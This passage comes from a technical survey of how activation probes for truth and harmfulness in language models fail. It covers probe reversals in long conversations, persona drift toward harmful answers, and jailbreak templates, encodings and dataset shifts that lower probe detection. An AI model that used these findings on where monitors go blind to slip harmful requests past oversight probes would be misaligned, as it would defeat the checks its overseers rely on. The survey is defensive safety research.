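In another script, two language models argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the sign of the margin switched back and forth with the side the script gave Gemma, although the facts and the topic stayed the same.

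A single exchange could also undo part of a reversal. At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added a message telling the model that it was being evaluated and asking it to review its replies, followed by a scripted answer that criticised those replies. The margin for chakra questions recovered substantially but did not become positive. The margin for general questions unexpectedly shrank, although the model still answered 94.8 percent of them correctly. A probe's signal can evidently weaken in a new context without a matching change in behaviour.

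Conversations in which the user asks for a story and the assistant supplies one had much less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin for questions about it. A story about a language model that shares Gemma's name and becomes conscious had a somewhat larger effect, but still far less than the conversation about consciousness. Mentioning an idea at length is therefore not enough to reverse the direction. It seems to matter whether the assistant has asserted the idea in its own voice, but the evidence is only two stories, and a story also differs from a dialogue in form.

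### Smaller models, another method and steering

The reversals were strong in the 27-billion-parameter model and somewhat weaker in the 12-billion one, while the 4-billion one showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to size itself or to the smallest model making less use of the conversation. Either way, testing a small model could fail to reveal the problem in a larger one.

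The researchers also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which finds a direction without labels by requiring the scores of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that, with no context, correctly classified at least 90 percent of held-out general questions. After a long conversation, these directions were often worse than chance on the topic questions and sometimes on general questions too. Dropping the labels therefore made the probe less stable.

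Steering required a direction that could affect the answer, so the researchers fitted a new one at the token just before the answer. With no prior conversation, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakra conversation, adding it made the model more likely to answer "no" to chakra questions. On consciousness questions, however, steering pushed answers the same way before and after the conversation. A developer who checked a steering vector in one long conversation could therefore get the opposite effect in another.

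### Belief, role or a misnamed direction

One explanation is that the conversation changed what the model believes. Models' stated opinions do change. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after the models debated or read. GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety queries after ten rounds of debate, and Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its political positions after reading long texts from the opposing side. The models' choices when using tools also changed.

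The new opinions did not depend much on particular facts in the text. When Geng and colleagues masked up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to a question, Grok 4 still changed its position in 83 to 90 percent of cases after reading conservative texts. They suggest that the overall framing of the material causes the change. Their study measured only answers and actions, so it cannot show whether an internal representation of truth also changed.

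Lampinen and colleagues favour role play as the explanation. We would not expect an ordinary belief to alternate with every message of an argument, or to change because someone replayed another model's words. Both changes make sense if the model represents answers from the viewpoint of the character it is currently playing. The weak effect of stories also fits, since the assistant is then an author and does not vouch for the story's claims. The incomplete recovery after the correction fits less well, because the chakra answers should have returned to their original order once the assistant became a critic, and they did not.

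A more direct study of role play found much smaller changes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B the identities of 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. With a system prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time. The team then used a truth probe to score false statements the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light, and false statements the character would have rejected. The believed statements scored somewhat higher than the rejected ones but stayed near the false end of the scale. Further training on in-character answers raised the believed statements' scores by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

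By comparison, fine-tuning the same model on bad medical advice raised false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. This kind of training is known to produce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful material behaves badly well beyond the subject of that material. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that such training changes a model's representation of truth, while ordinary role play mostly changes what the model says.

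The two studies may differ because of what the model had already said. In Gemma's conversations, the assistant's turns repeatedly made the kind of claim that the questions tested. The historical prompts described a character without stating most of the character's errors. No one has tested this explanation by varying the assertions while keeping the role fixed.

The direction may also never have represented factuality. Opposite day showed this for the first version, and other probes have similar trouble. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked a model to speak as a dishonest person and labeled true statements as lies, because they broke the user's expectation. A probe that followed the facts would have an AUROC near 0 on these labels, and one that followed the expectation would be near 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements reached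 about 0.55, so they followed neither. A single probe trained on every kind of data performed well on all of them.

The same confusion can appear with ordinary factual errors. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then applied it unchanged after the user asked again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose for 79 of 80 questions that the model answered wrongly both times. It also rose when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it. The score therefore followed the answer the model settled on, whether or not it was true. The pattern had some support in Llama-3-8B but did not hold on new questions in four other models.

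A truth probe should be somewhat sensitive to context, since whether "the children are wet" is true depends on which children the text has described. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that truth probes respond to relevant premises, but also to unrelated sentences and strings of random characters. Moving a premise's activation along the truth direction also tended to change the probe's score for the statement that followed. So a truth direction can play a part in the model's inferences and still respond to text that has no bearing on whether the statement is true.

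The role-play explanation and the doubt about the direction's meaning are compatible. A direction might represent what the current speaker would present as true. When a helpful assistant answers short questions, that almost always matches the facts, and the difference appears only when the speaker changes. This would explain most of what Lampinen and colleagues observed, but it is inferred from behaviour and scores, and nobody has traced the mechanism inside the model. A change of belief is less likely, but the incomplete recovery leaves it possible.

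### Persona drift and the assistant axis

If the speaker's role determines how to interpret a score, it would help to measure the role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built such a measure for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and collected up to 1,200 answers per character. For each character they averaged the activations over the answers in which the model played the part. The axis is the average for the model's default behaviour minus the average over the characters:

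$$v=\mu_{\text{assistant}}-\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mu_r$$

A low score along $v$ means the model is far from its usual assistant persona. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction but treats it only as a measuring scale, since other directions might capture the persona equally well.

The team then had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI, a change called persona drift. The consciousness conversation replayed to Gemma is also about the nature of AI.

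The position on the axis could change quickly. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. This is consistent with the rapid swings in the scripted argument. The history may still matter, because the user's latest message depends on the conversation before it.

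Models may be less stable in long coding sessions than these short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) compared 23 models from 10 organisations in long automated coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially, mostly in tone and in how they described themselves. Summarising the earlier context did not reliably reset the persona, but inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored it.

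Drift is also linked to harmful answers. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues gave the model a role and an innocent question, then asked a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position on the axis accounts for only 15 to 27 percent of the variation in harmful answers. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

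In one case, Qwen played an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it consistently gave unethical information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

The researchers also prevented the drift directly, with a method called activation capping. If $h$ is an activation, $v$ the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ a minimum value, the model uses

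$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0)$$

Capping raises an activation's component along the axis to $\tau$ if it is below $\tau$, and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged. Applied at 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama, capping cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent with no loss on four ability tests. The team chose the layers and $\tau$ using the same kind of jailbreak, so the benefit against new attacks could be smaller.

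Capping relies on a fixed direction keeping its effect as the conversation changes, and in these tests the direction did keep its effect. Evidently, a model can move along one direction whose meaning stays fairly stable while true and false answers switch order along another.

### What carries over to harm

No one has shown that a harmfulness direction reverses during a conversation as the factuality direction did. Lampinen and colleagues' closest result concerns the ethics direction, which they tracked only through opposite day. For harm itself, Husieva and Alvarez's results point more towards a partial rotation than a reversal, and suggest that multi-turn attacks may transform the representation of harm instead of merely hiding it.

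Lampinen and colleagues placed an answer in the assistant's turn and recorded its activation, while many safety probes use the end of the user's message. The researchers acknowledge that asking the test question may itself have changed the role the model was playing. Their evidence comes from a handful of conversations, several chosen because they were extreme.

The finding about training data is more likely to apply to safety probes, because it does not depend on what the direction represents. Adding opposite-day examples to the training data fixed the reversal on opposite day but not the reversals in the consciousness and chakra conversations. A safety probe trained on one kind of role play could fail in the same way on another, and detecting that failure would require labelled examples of the new kind.

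A developer also could not repair such a failure by changing the detector's sign for the whole conversation. After the chakra conversation, that would have corrected the order of the chakra answers but reversed the order of the general science answers. The failure would also be easy to miss in a check that used general questions, because at that point the detector still put the answers to those questions in the right order, and the model answered 95 percent of them correctly.

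## Harmful requests in unfamiliar framing

A safety boundary can also fail on a single message. An attacker can put a harmful request inside a role play, a fixed template or an odd format such as a simple code. This changes the activations that a probe reads, although the request is the same. Even a plainly worded request can be unfamiliar if it comes from a dataset whose writers phrased their requests differently.

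### Plain requests from another dataset

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested plain requests on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes on the models' internal representations of the last token at the last layer. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes correctly classified at least 98 percent of held-out prompts from the same sources.

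The team then tested the probes on three new datasets, one harmless (Dolly) and two harmful (HarmBench and AdvBench). Wang and colleagues summarise the loss of accuracy as 15 to 99 points. Accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points on the harmful sets and by 4 to 21 points on Dolly. The table gives the percentage of prompts flagged by probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions.

| Model | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
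|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.4 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

On six of the seven models, the probe flagged harmless Dolly prompts more often than harmful HarmBench ones, which is worse than flagging at random. The probe probably learned to separate questions from instructions, because the harmful prompts in its training data (ForbiddenQuestions) were questions and the harmless ones (Alpaca) were mostly instructions. HarmBench and AdvBench requests are also mostly instructions, so the probe would tend to score them as harmless. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval did better, but still flagged only 10.5 to 43.4 percent of the harmful prompts.

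### The cues that the probes learned

Wang and colleagues first checked whether the original task could be done without activations. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84 to 100 percent accurate on familiar data, and usually above 95 percent. So the test was easy, though the probe could still have relied on something better than word counts.

Two rewriting experiments give more direct evidence. In the first, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous content of harmful prompts with harmless content but kept the grammar and length, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless prompts. In the second, GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench to break the original sentence patterns, and the share flagged fell from 64–79 percent to 0–17 percent. Since the content was harmless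 both times, the wording pattern must have caused most of the false alarms. The harmful originals were not rephrased, so the experiments don't show whether the probes could still detect harm without the familiar pattern.

Vocabulary mattered too. The probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which use words such as "kill" innocently.

Changing the layer or the type of classifier did not solve the problem. Probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models detected 23 to 46 percent of AdvBench prompts. Logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the rewritten prompts. Yet three of the models classified 96.5 to 100 percent of prompts correctly when the researchers asked them whether a request was harmful. The models could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but a classifier could separate the training data without using that distinction.

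Training probes on more varied data seems to reduce the drop in performance, since Fomin's probes, trained on many datasets, still ranked prompts fairly well on a dataset left out of training.

### The same request inside a template

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) kept the requests the same and changed only their framing. The probes followed the design of SafeSwitch, a defence that applies a probe at the last token of the prompt and, if the probe flags the prompt, activates a component that makes refusal more likely. After training on plain harmful and harmless prompts, the probes detected 96 to 100 percent of the plain requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, so they transferred well to new datasets.

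Doda next took held-out harmful requests from a benchmark called SorryBench and inserted them into jailbreak templates, which made 900 prompts.

| Model | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | Plain requests detected | Requests in templates detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3 7B | 36.0% | 95.0% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0% | 95.0% | 72.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.5% | 94.6% | 86.9% |

A lower threshold would catch more of the wrapped requests, but the probes already flagged a quarter to a third of the XSTest prompts. Without an AUROC for separating wrapped harmful requests from wrapped harmless ones, it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from an offset in the probe scores.

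The probe might have been too small. It first reduces each activation to 64 numbers, each a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so anything those sums leave out cannot affect the score. When Doda increased the 64 numbers to 1,024, detection of wrapped requests rose from 72.2 to 78.0 percent on Llama, hardly changed on Mistral and fell from 63.6 to 55.7 percent on OLMo3.

To find out where the missed requests had gone, Doda measured how much of a direction $d$ the probe can read. If $\Pi_W$ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the probe's 64 sets of weights, that share is

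$$E_W(d)=\frac{\|\Pi_W d\|^2}{\|d\|^2}$$

The share was 9.0 to 12.6 percent for the direction from harmless to harmful training prompts, and 2.4 to 3.5 percent for the direction from harmless training prompts to missed jailbreaks. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions would average 1.6 percent, so the missed jailbreaks differed from harmless prompts mostly in ways that barely affect the score. This fits a rotation, but the comparison is between long templates and plain prompts, so much of the difference may reflect the template rather than harm.

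### Whether earlier tokens hold the missing signal

The last token comes after the whole template, so the evidence of harm might be stronger at the request itself. Doda ran the same probe at every token of the prompt. Doda could locate the original request, word for word, in 35 to 55 percent of the missed jailbreaks, depending on the model. In all of these, the probe's score passed the threshold somewhere within the request. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token.

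Harmless XSTest prompts weaken this evidence because their maximum scores also averaged 0.998 on Llama. A detector that used the highest score at any token flagged every jailbreak and every XSTest prompt on all three models. The probe was trained only on last tokens, so applying it at other positions also changes the context, and a high score there may not indicate harm.

Doda got much better results from the sequence of activations. The method fits two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as switching between a few unobserved states. One learns from plain harmful prompts and the other from plain harmless ones. For a sequence $z_{1:T}$ of compressed activations, the score compares how probable each model makes it:

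$$s(z_{1:T})=\frac1T\big[\log p_{\text{harm}}(z_{1:T})-\log p_{\text{benign}}(z_{1:T})\big]$$

This method detected 97 to 98 percent of the wrapped requests and flagged 6 to 15 percent of XSTest, although its training data contained no jailbreaks. So the choice of the last token was probably part of the problem. But the test had no harmless requests inside the same templates, so the method may partly detect templates. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool and leaves tests with jailbreaks of controlled length to future work.

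### Attack styles left out of training

Adding jailbreaks to the training data works for the attack styles that the data includes. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) wrote each of 300 harmful requests in plain form and in 35 attack styles, for a total of 10,800 prompts. They trained probes on activations at the last token to predict whether each attack would succeed. With all styles in the training data, the probes were right 70 to 89 percent of the time on five models, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

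The team then repeated the training ten times, each time leaving out one of the ten most successful styles and testing on it. Average accuracy ranged from 41 to 79 percent, depending on the model and type of probe. Ministral 8B, which had little safety training, had the highest averages, at 74 to 79 percent. No average exceeded 64 percent on the other four models, and curved boundaries did not consistently outperform flat ones.

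Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt. Their results support this, but accuracy at a fixed threshold can't show whether two jailbreaks use different features or the same feature with shifted values. Success rates also varied widely between jailbreak styles, so a threshold suited to balanced training data would be wrong for many styles even if the ranking of prompts transferred.

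### Successful attacks can score lower than failed ones

That study used only harmful prompts, and its probes predicted only which ones would work. Most safety probes instead learn to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that on Llama 3.1 8B, attacks that scored higher on this kind of probe were less likely to succeed, the opposite of what developers may assume.

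The paper tests 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each presented both plainly and in a jailbreak wrapper, with the same five kinds of wrapper for both classes. Its main score uses attention instead of activations. The score measures how much the last token attends to three fixed vectors inserted near the start of the prompt, so the place of measurement stays the same when the wrapper changes.

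Wrapping raised the share of harmful requests that obtained harmful output from 5 to 27 percent. The score's AUROC for separating harmful from harmless requests fell from 0.936 to 0.803, which is still useful. But among the 100 wrapped harmful requests, its AUROC for separating the 27 that obtained harmful output from the 73 that did not was 0.220, so the requests that failed usually scored higher. Four other measurements, including one based on the model's tendency to refuse, had AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248 for the same comparison.

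A filter built on this score would mostly block attacks that the model already refuses. With a threshold meant to allow 5 percent false positives, it blocked 42.5 percent of the failed attacks and 14.8 percent of the successful ones. It still reduced the number of successful attacks from 27 to 23.

A selection effect could explain the reversal. If refusal depends partly on the same internal evidence that the score measures, the attacks that succeed will tend to be those that weakened this evidence. Luo and colleagues did not establish the cause. The reversal was stronger on Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.078, though that figure is based on only ten successful attacks. On Mistral the AUROC was 0.470, close to chance, but Mistral complied with 68 percent of the plain harmful requests, so there was little refusal for an attack to overcome.

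The internal signals did contain information about success. When the team trained on outcomes instead of harmfulness, the AUROC was 0.930, and 0.875 on a wrapper type left out of training. It fell to 0.725 on WildJailbreak, a more varied collection. This transfer looks better than what Kirch and colleagues found, probably because the team's five wrappers were all templates, while Kirch and colleagues' 35 styles ranged from invented personas to coded text. The two teams also used different measures, AUROC and accuracy.

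Luo and colleagues also tested prompts encoded in three simple ways. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, the harmfulness score had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. When they encoded the harmless prompts too, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, which is about chance, and four other models gave similar results. The first test had measured whether a prompt was encoded, and a simple character statistic could detect that almost perfectly. Refitting the score on encoded prompts of both classes would show whether the classes are still separated, but along a different direction, or whether they overlap.

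### The boundary as a closed region

An earlier proposal by Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, explains these misses by suggesting that a model recognises harm only within a closed region of activation space. A jailbreak would then succeed by leaving the region in any direction, without having to cross a plane to the harmless side. Under this account, a model whose boundary is drawn around known harmful requests would treat any sufficiently unfamiliar request as safe.

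Gao and colleagues mapped the last-token activations of 32,507 prompts in Vicuna-7B onto two dimensions. Harmful requests that the model refused formed a cluster, and successful jailbreaks from seven methods lay mostly outside it, often apart from the harmless prompts too. The harmful and harmless groups overlapped, which Gao and colleagues took as evidence that no flat boundary separates them. But groups that overlap in two dimensions may be separable in thousands, and Wang and colleagues' probes separated familiar data almost perfectly using activations from other models.

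In a second experiment, the researchers moved the activations of harmful requests by increasing distances in random directions. The model refused more than 99 percent of the requests at first, then fewer as the distance grew, with a sharp drop at a certain distance in each layer. A closed region would produce this pattern, but so might general damage to the model's processing, since a large random change can disrupt much more than refusal.

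Their defence pulls extreme values back towards the average. In a few early and middle layers, it replaces an entry $x$ of the activation with

$$x'=\alpha\tanh\big(\beta(x-\mu)\big)+\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the layer's mean, $\alpha$ limits how far the result can lie from it, and $\beta$ controls how soon the limit takes effect. Gao and colleagues report that the defence stopped over 98 percent of attacks on average. On Vicuna-7B, however, it stopped only 44, 58 and 76 percent of three of the four attacks in their main comparison, up from 6, 10 and 30 percent without it. They tested single messages only.

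### When the same topic has a legitimate use

Unfamiliar framing can also make a dangerous topic acceptable. A security analyst who asks what a malicious program does may use the same technical terms as someone who wants to spread it. *The Entanglement Wall* describes the correct label as a function of the text, the person's intent and the context, such as the person's role and authorisation:

$$H=h(T,I,C)$$

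A probe cannot take authorisation into account if nothing in the conversation reveals it.

The paper tests an easier case, in which the text does state the difference between the harmful and the legitimate request. Each of its 450 pairs has one of each, on the same topic and in a similar form. The paper's five detectors were fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca. With their original thresholds, they flagged 94 to 100 percent of the harmful requests in the main set of 70 pairs, but also 69 to 99 percent of the legitimate ones. The detectors combined activations from every token, so these false positives cannot be caused by reading only the last token.

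The same detectors flagged at most 1.2 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Doda's probes flagged 23 to 36 percent of that benchmark, and Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40 to 80 percent. Sentence form may again explain part of the difference, since AdvBench consists of instructions and XSTest mostly of questions. A low false positive rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a probe will not flag legitimate work on dangerous topics.

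Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher 83 to 93 percent of the time. Scores ranked requests less accurately across pairs, which suggests that the topic itself shifts the score. If so, a legitimate question about malware can score above a harmful request on a milder subject, and no single threshold would classify both correctly.

Other classifiers trained on the same source data made the opposite mistake. They detected only 20 to 67 percent of the harmful requests, though they flagged at most 21 percent of the legitimate ones. On three models, classifiers refitted on some of the pairs did much better, with an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on the remaining pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on two further sets of pairs. So the activations for harmful and legitimate requests did not overlap completely, and the original boundary was in the wrong place.

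It is less certain that the refitted classifiers had learned to judge a request's purpose. A language model wrote the pairs in the main set, and a classifier that used only word counts reached 0.955 after training on them. The pairs evidently still contained verbal cues to the right answer that real requests from analysts and attackers might lack.

### Asking the model to classify the request

Models can often identify a harmful request when asked, so a probe might work better if the model has just been asked. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) follow the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the end of the instruction. The system then discards the instruction before answering the user, so the method adds little computation.

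The tests covered three models and 13 datasets, nine of which contained malicious prompts, and the test dataset was always left out of training. The instruction raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5 9B. The gains were largest where the probe had been weakest. On HarmBench, for example, AUROC on Llama rose from 0.809 to 0.911.

To find out what caused the gain, David and Fomin varied the instruction. Asking the model to sort the input into classes "A" and "B", without explaining either, improved the ranking on Llama and Gemma about as much as naming the real classes. An irrelevant sentence didn't improve the ranking on Llama but helped somewhat on Gemma. Without an instruction, the directions from harmless to malicious prompts in Gemma were nearly perpendicular between datasets, with an average cosine of 0.18. A classification instruction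 raised the average to 0.90. In Gemma, the instruction seems to undo much of the rotation between datasets before the activation reaches the probe.

Naming the real classes mattered more when the detector was limited to flagging 1 percent of harmless prompts. It raised average detection from 31 to 51 percent on Llama and from 18 to 42 percent on Gemma, but only from 30 to 35 percent on Qwen. The unexplained "A" and "B" labels lowered detection on Llama by 8 points. Even with the better instruction, the probes missed about half or more of the malicious prompts. On Mosscap, a collection of prompt injections, detection on Qwen fell from 14.9 to 0.5 percent.

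David and Fomin do not claim that the probe now recognises harm itself. Their datasets include jailbreaks, but they did not test the same request in different framings, as Doda did, or compare legitimate and harmful requests on the same topic. They also did not test conversations, tables or code, and they call any benefit there a conjecture.

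## Probes on unseen datasets, and methods that seek what stays constant

A probe's result on a single new dataset depends heavily on which dataset the researcher picked, so Fomin used many. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains the probe on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The results show how far ordinary tests overstate a probe's performance. Having several datasets also lets researchers use invariance methods, which look for features whose relation to harm is the same in every dataset. These methods are appealing in theory, but they need more varied data than safety researchers usually have.

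### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's collection has 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a tool's output. The harmless prompts include everyday instructions and old company emails. Two of the password datasets were so similar that Fomin merged them for testing, which left 17.

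The probe was a logistic regression on the activation at the end of the user's message. Fomin first tested it by cross-validation, the usual method, which splits all the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Prompts from every dataset therefore appear in both the training and the test data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing, which tests on each dataset after training on the others, gave much lower scores.

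| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the gap at 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the two values for the smallest model differ by 16.9.

Results on individual datasets varied far more. On Llama-3.1-8B, with the threshold fixed at a probability of 0.5, the probe caught 90.8 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8 percent of those in HarmBench. Success on one model is also weak evidence about another. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, the probe caught 98.9 percent with Llama-3.1-8B, but the same procedure caught none with Qwen-3.5-2B and 64.8 percent at the last layer of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

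Reading the last template token instead raised detection on HarmBench from 43 to 65 percent but lowered detection of injections in emails from 71 to 29 percent. No combination of layer and token was best on every dataset.

Part of the loss probably comes from an offset in scores between datasets. Fomin pooled the scores from all the left-out datasets before calculating the AUROC, so it compares harmful prompts from one dataset with harmless prompts from others. An offset lowers this pooled AUROC without changing the AUROC within any dataset. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, which is consistent with such an offset. But the ranking within a dataset was also sometimes poor, with AUROC ranging from 0.994 down to 0.655 among the six datasets that contain both classes.

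In cross-validation, when the training data included every dataset, one flat boundary ranked nearly all the prompts correctly. The joint error in Ben-David and colleagues' bound therefore seems small, though a developer without labels from the new dataset could not find the boundary that achieves it.

Related training data can greatly affect accuracy. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, average accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1 to 44.6 percent. Leaving out all the jailbreak datasets together, or all the injection datasets, lowered accuracy by only about one point more than leaving them out one at a time.

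### Recognising the dataset instead of the harm

Of the 17 datasets, six are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label. A probe that has learned to recognize old company emails will score them as harmless, which improves its cross-validation results.

Such features are easy to find, since Fomin's classifier could usually identify which dataset a prompt came from, while guessing would be right 5.6 percent of the time. The classifier did best with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero.

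Single-class datasets are only part of the explanation. On five of the mixed datasets, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the probe had not trained on the dataset. (Fomin excluded the sixth because 95 percent of its prompts are malicious.)

To find the features responsible, Fomin measured how much of its weight each feature $j$ keeps when a dataset disappears from training:

$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

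Here $w_j$ is the weight after training on all the datasets and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is the weight after training without dataset $i$. A value near 1 means no single dataset is responsible for the weight. Of the 50 autoencoder features with the largest weights on Llama, 14 had a value below 0.5, and one of these kept only 3 percent of its weight when one dataset was left out. The count would be 7 with a cutoff of 0.3 and 28 with a cutoff of 0.7.

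Deleting the 14 features changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap.

A probe can exploit such cues even in a model that has learned nothing. The developers of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, released checkpoints (copies saved throughout training). At the first checkpoint the weights are random, yet the difference of means between harmful prompts from BeaverTails and harmless ones from Alpaca gives a very high AUROC on new prompts from the same two sources. This requires no knowledge of harm, because the two datasets use different words and even random weights turn different words into different activations.

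Rewriting the test prompts in a different vocabulary lowers AUROC at early checkpoints from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm, though it stays near the maximum for violence and privacy. When the harmless test prompts copy the sentence structure of the harmful ones, AUROC starts close to 0.5 and rises over training. The finished model therefore represents something closer to harm, but a high AUROC on familiar data is not evidence of this. A probe on an untrained copy of the model is a useful baseline because it shows how much of the score the words alone can produce.

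### One classifier that is best everywhere

With a single dataset, a developer can't tell a lasting sign of harm from an accident of how the prompts were collected. Several datasets can help, since such accidents should differ between them. Invariant risk minimization, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, turns this idea into a training objective.

Each dataset counts as an environment. The method learns a function $\varphi$ that turns an input into features, and a classifier $\beta$ that uses those features. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$ and there are $E$ environments, the objective is

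$$\min_{\varphi,\beta}\ \frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}R^e(\varphi,\beta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta\in\arg\min_{\beta'}R^e(\varphi,\beta')\ \text{ for every } e$$

Without the constraint, this is ordinary training on the average loss. The constraint requires one classifier to be the best in every environment, given the features. Suppose 90 percent of questions are harmful in one dataset and 60 percent in another. The best weight for "this is a question" then differs, so no classifier that uses this feature alone can be best in both datasets, and $\varphi$ has to discard it.

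Solving the constrained problem exactly is difficult. In practice the method adds a penalty that is zero when no small change to $\beta$ would reduce the loss in any environment:

$$\min_{\varphi,\beta}\ \frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\Big[R^e(\varphi,\beta)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_\beta R^e(\varphi,\beta)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strictly training enforces the constraint (it is unrelated to the joint error).

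Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, describe a case where the method works as intended. Two features each predict a binary label. The first is wrong 25 percent of the time in every environment. The second is wrong 10 percent of the time in one training environment and 20 percent in the other. Ordinary training follows the second feature because it is more accurate. In a new environment where the second feature is wrong 90 percent of the time, the ordinary classifier is also wrong 90 percent of the time. Invariant risk minimization uses only the first feature and is still wrong 25 percent of the time.

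For a safety probe, the first feature might be a weak sign of harmful purpose and the second a strong cue from the wording. Leaving out the wording cue would make the invariant probe less accurate on the source data but more stable across datasets.

### How many datasets the guarantee requires

Two environments were enough in that example because only one feature changed. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many it takes when more features change. In their model, a label $y$ is 1 or −1, and each example has a group of stable features $z_c$ and a group of environment-specific features $z_e$:

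$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The mean $\mu_c$ and spread $\sigma_c$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ depend on the environment. The learner receives a mixture of the two groups and has unlimited data from each training environment. Let $d_e$ be the number of environment-specific features.

If the mixture is linear and there are more environments than environment-specific features ($E>d_e$), then under mild conditions the method uses only the stable features and works in every possible environment. If $E\le d_e$, the best solution to the objective relies on environment-specific features.

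The second result follows from a count of equations. For a feature with class means at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the best weight is $2\mu/\sigma^2$. Now look for a direction $p$ of length 1 along which this weight is the same in every training environment:

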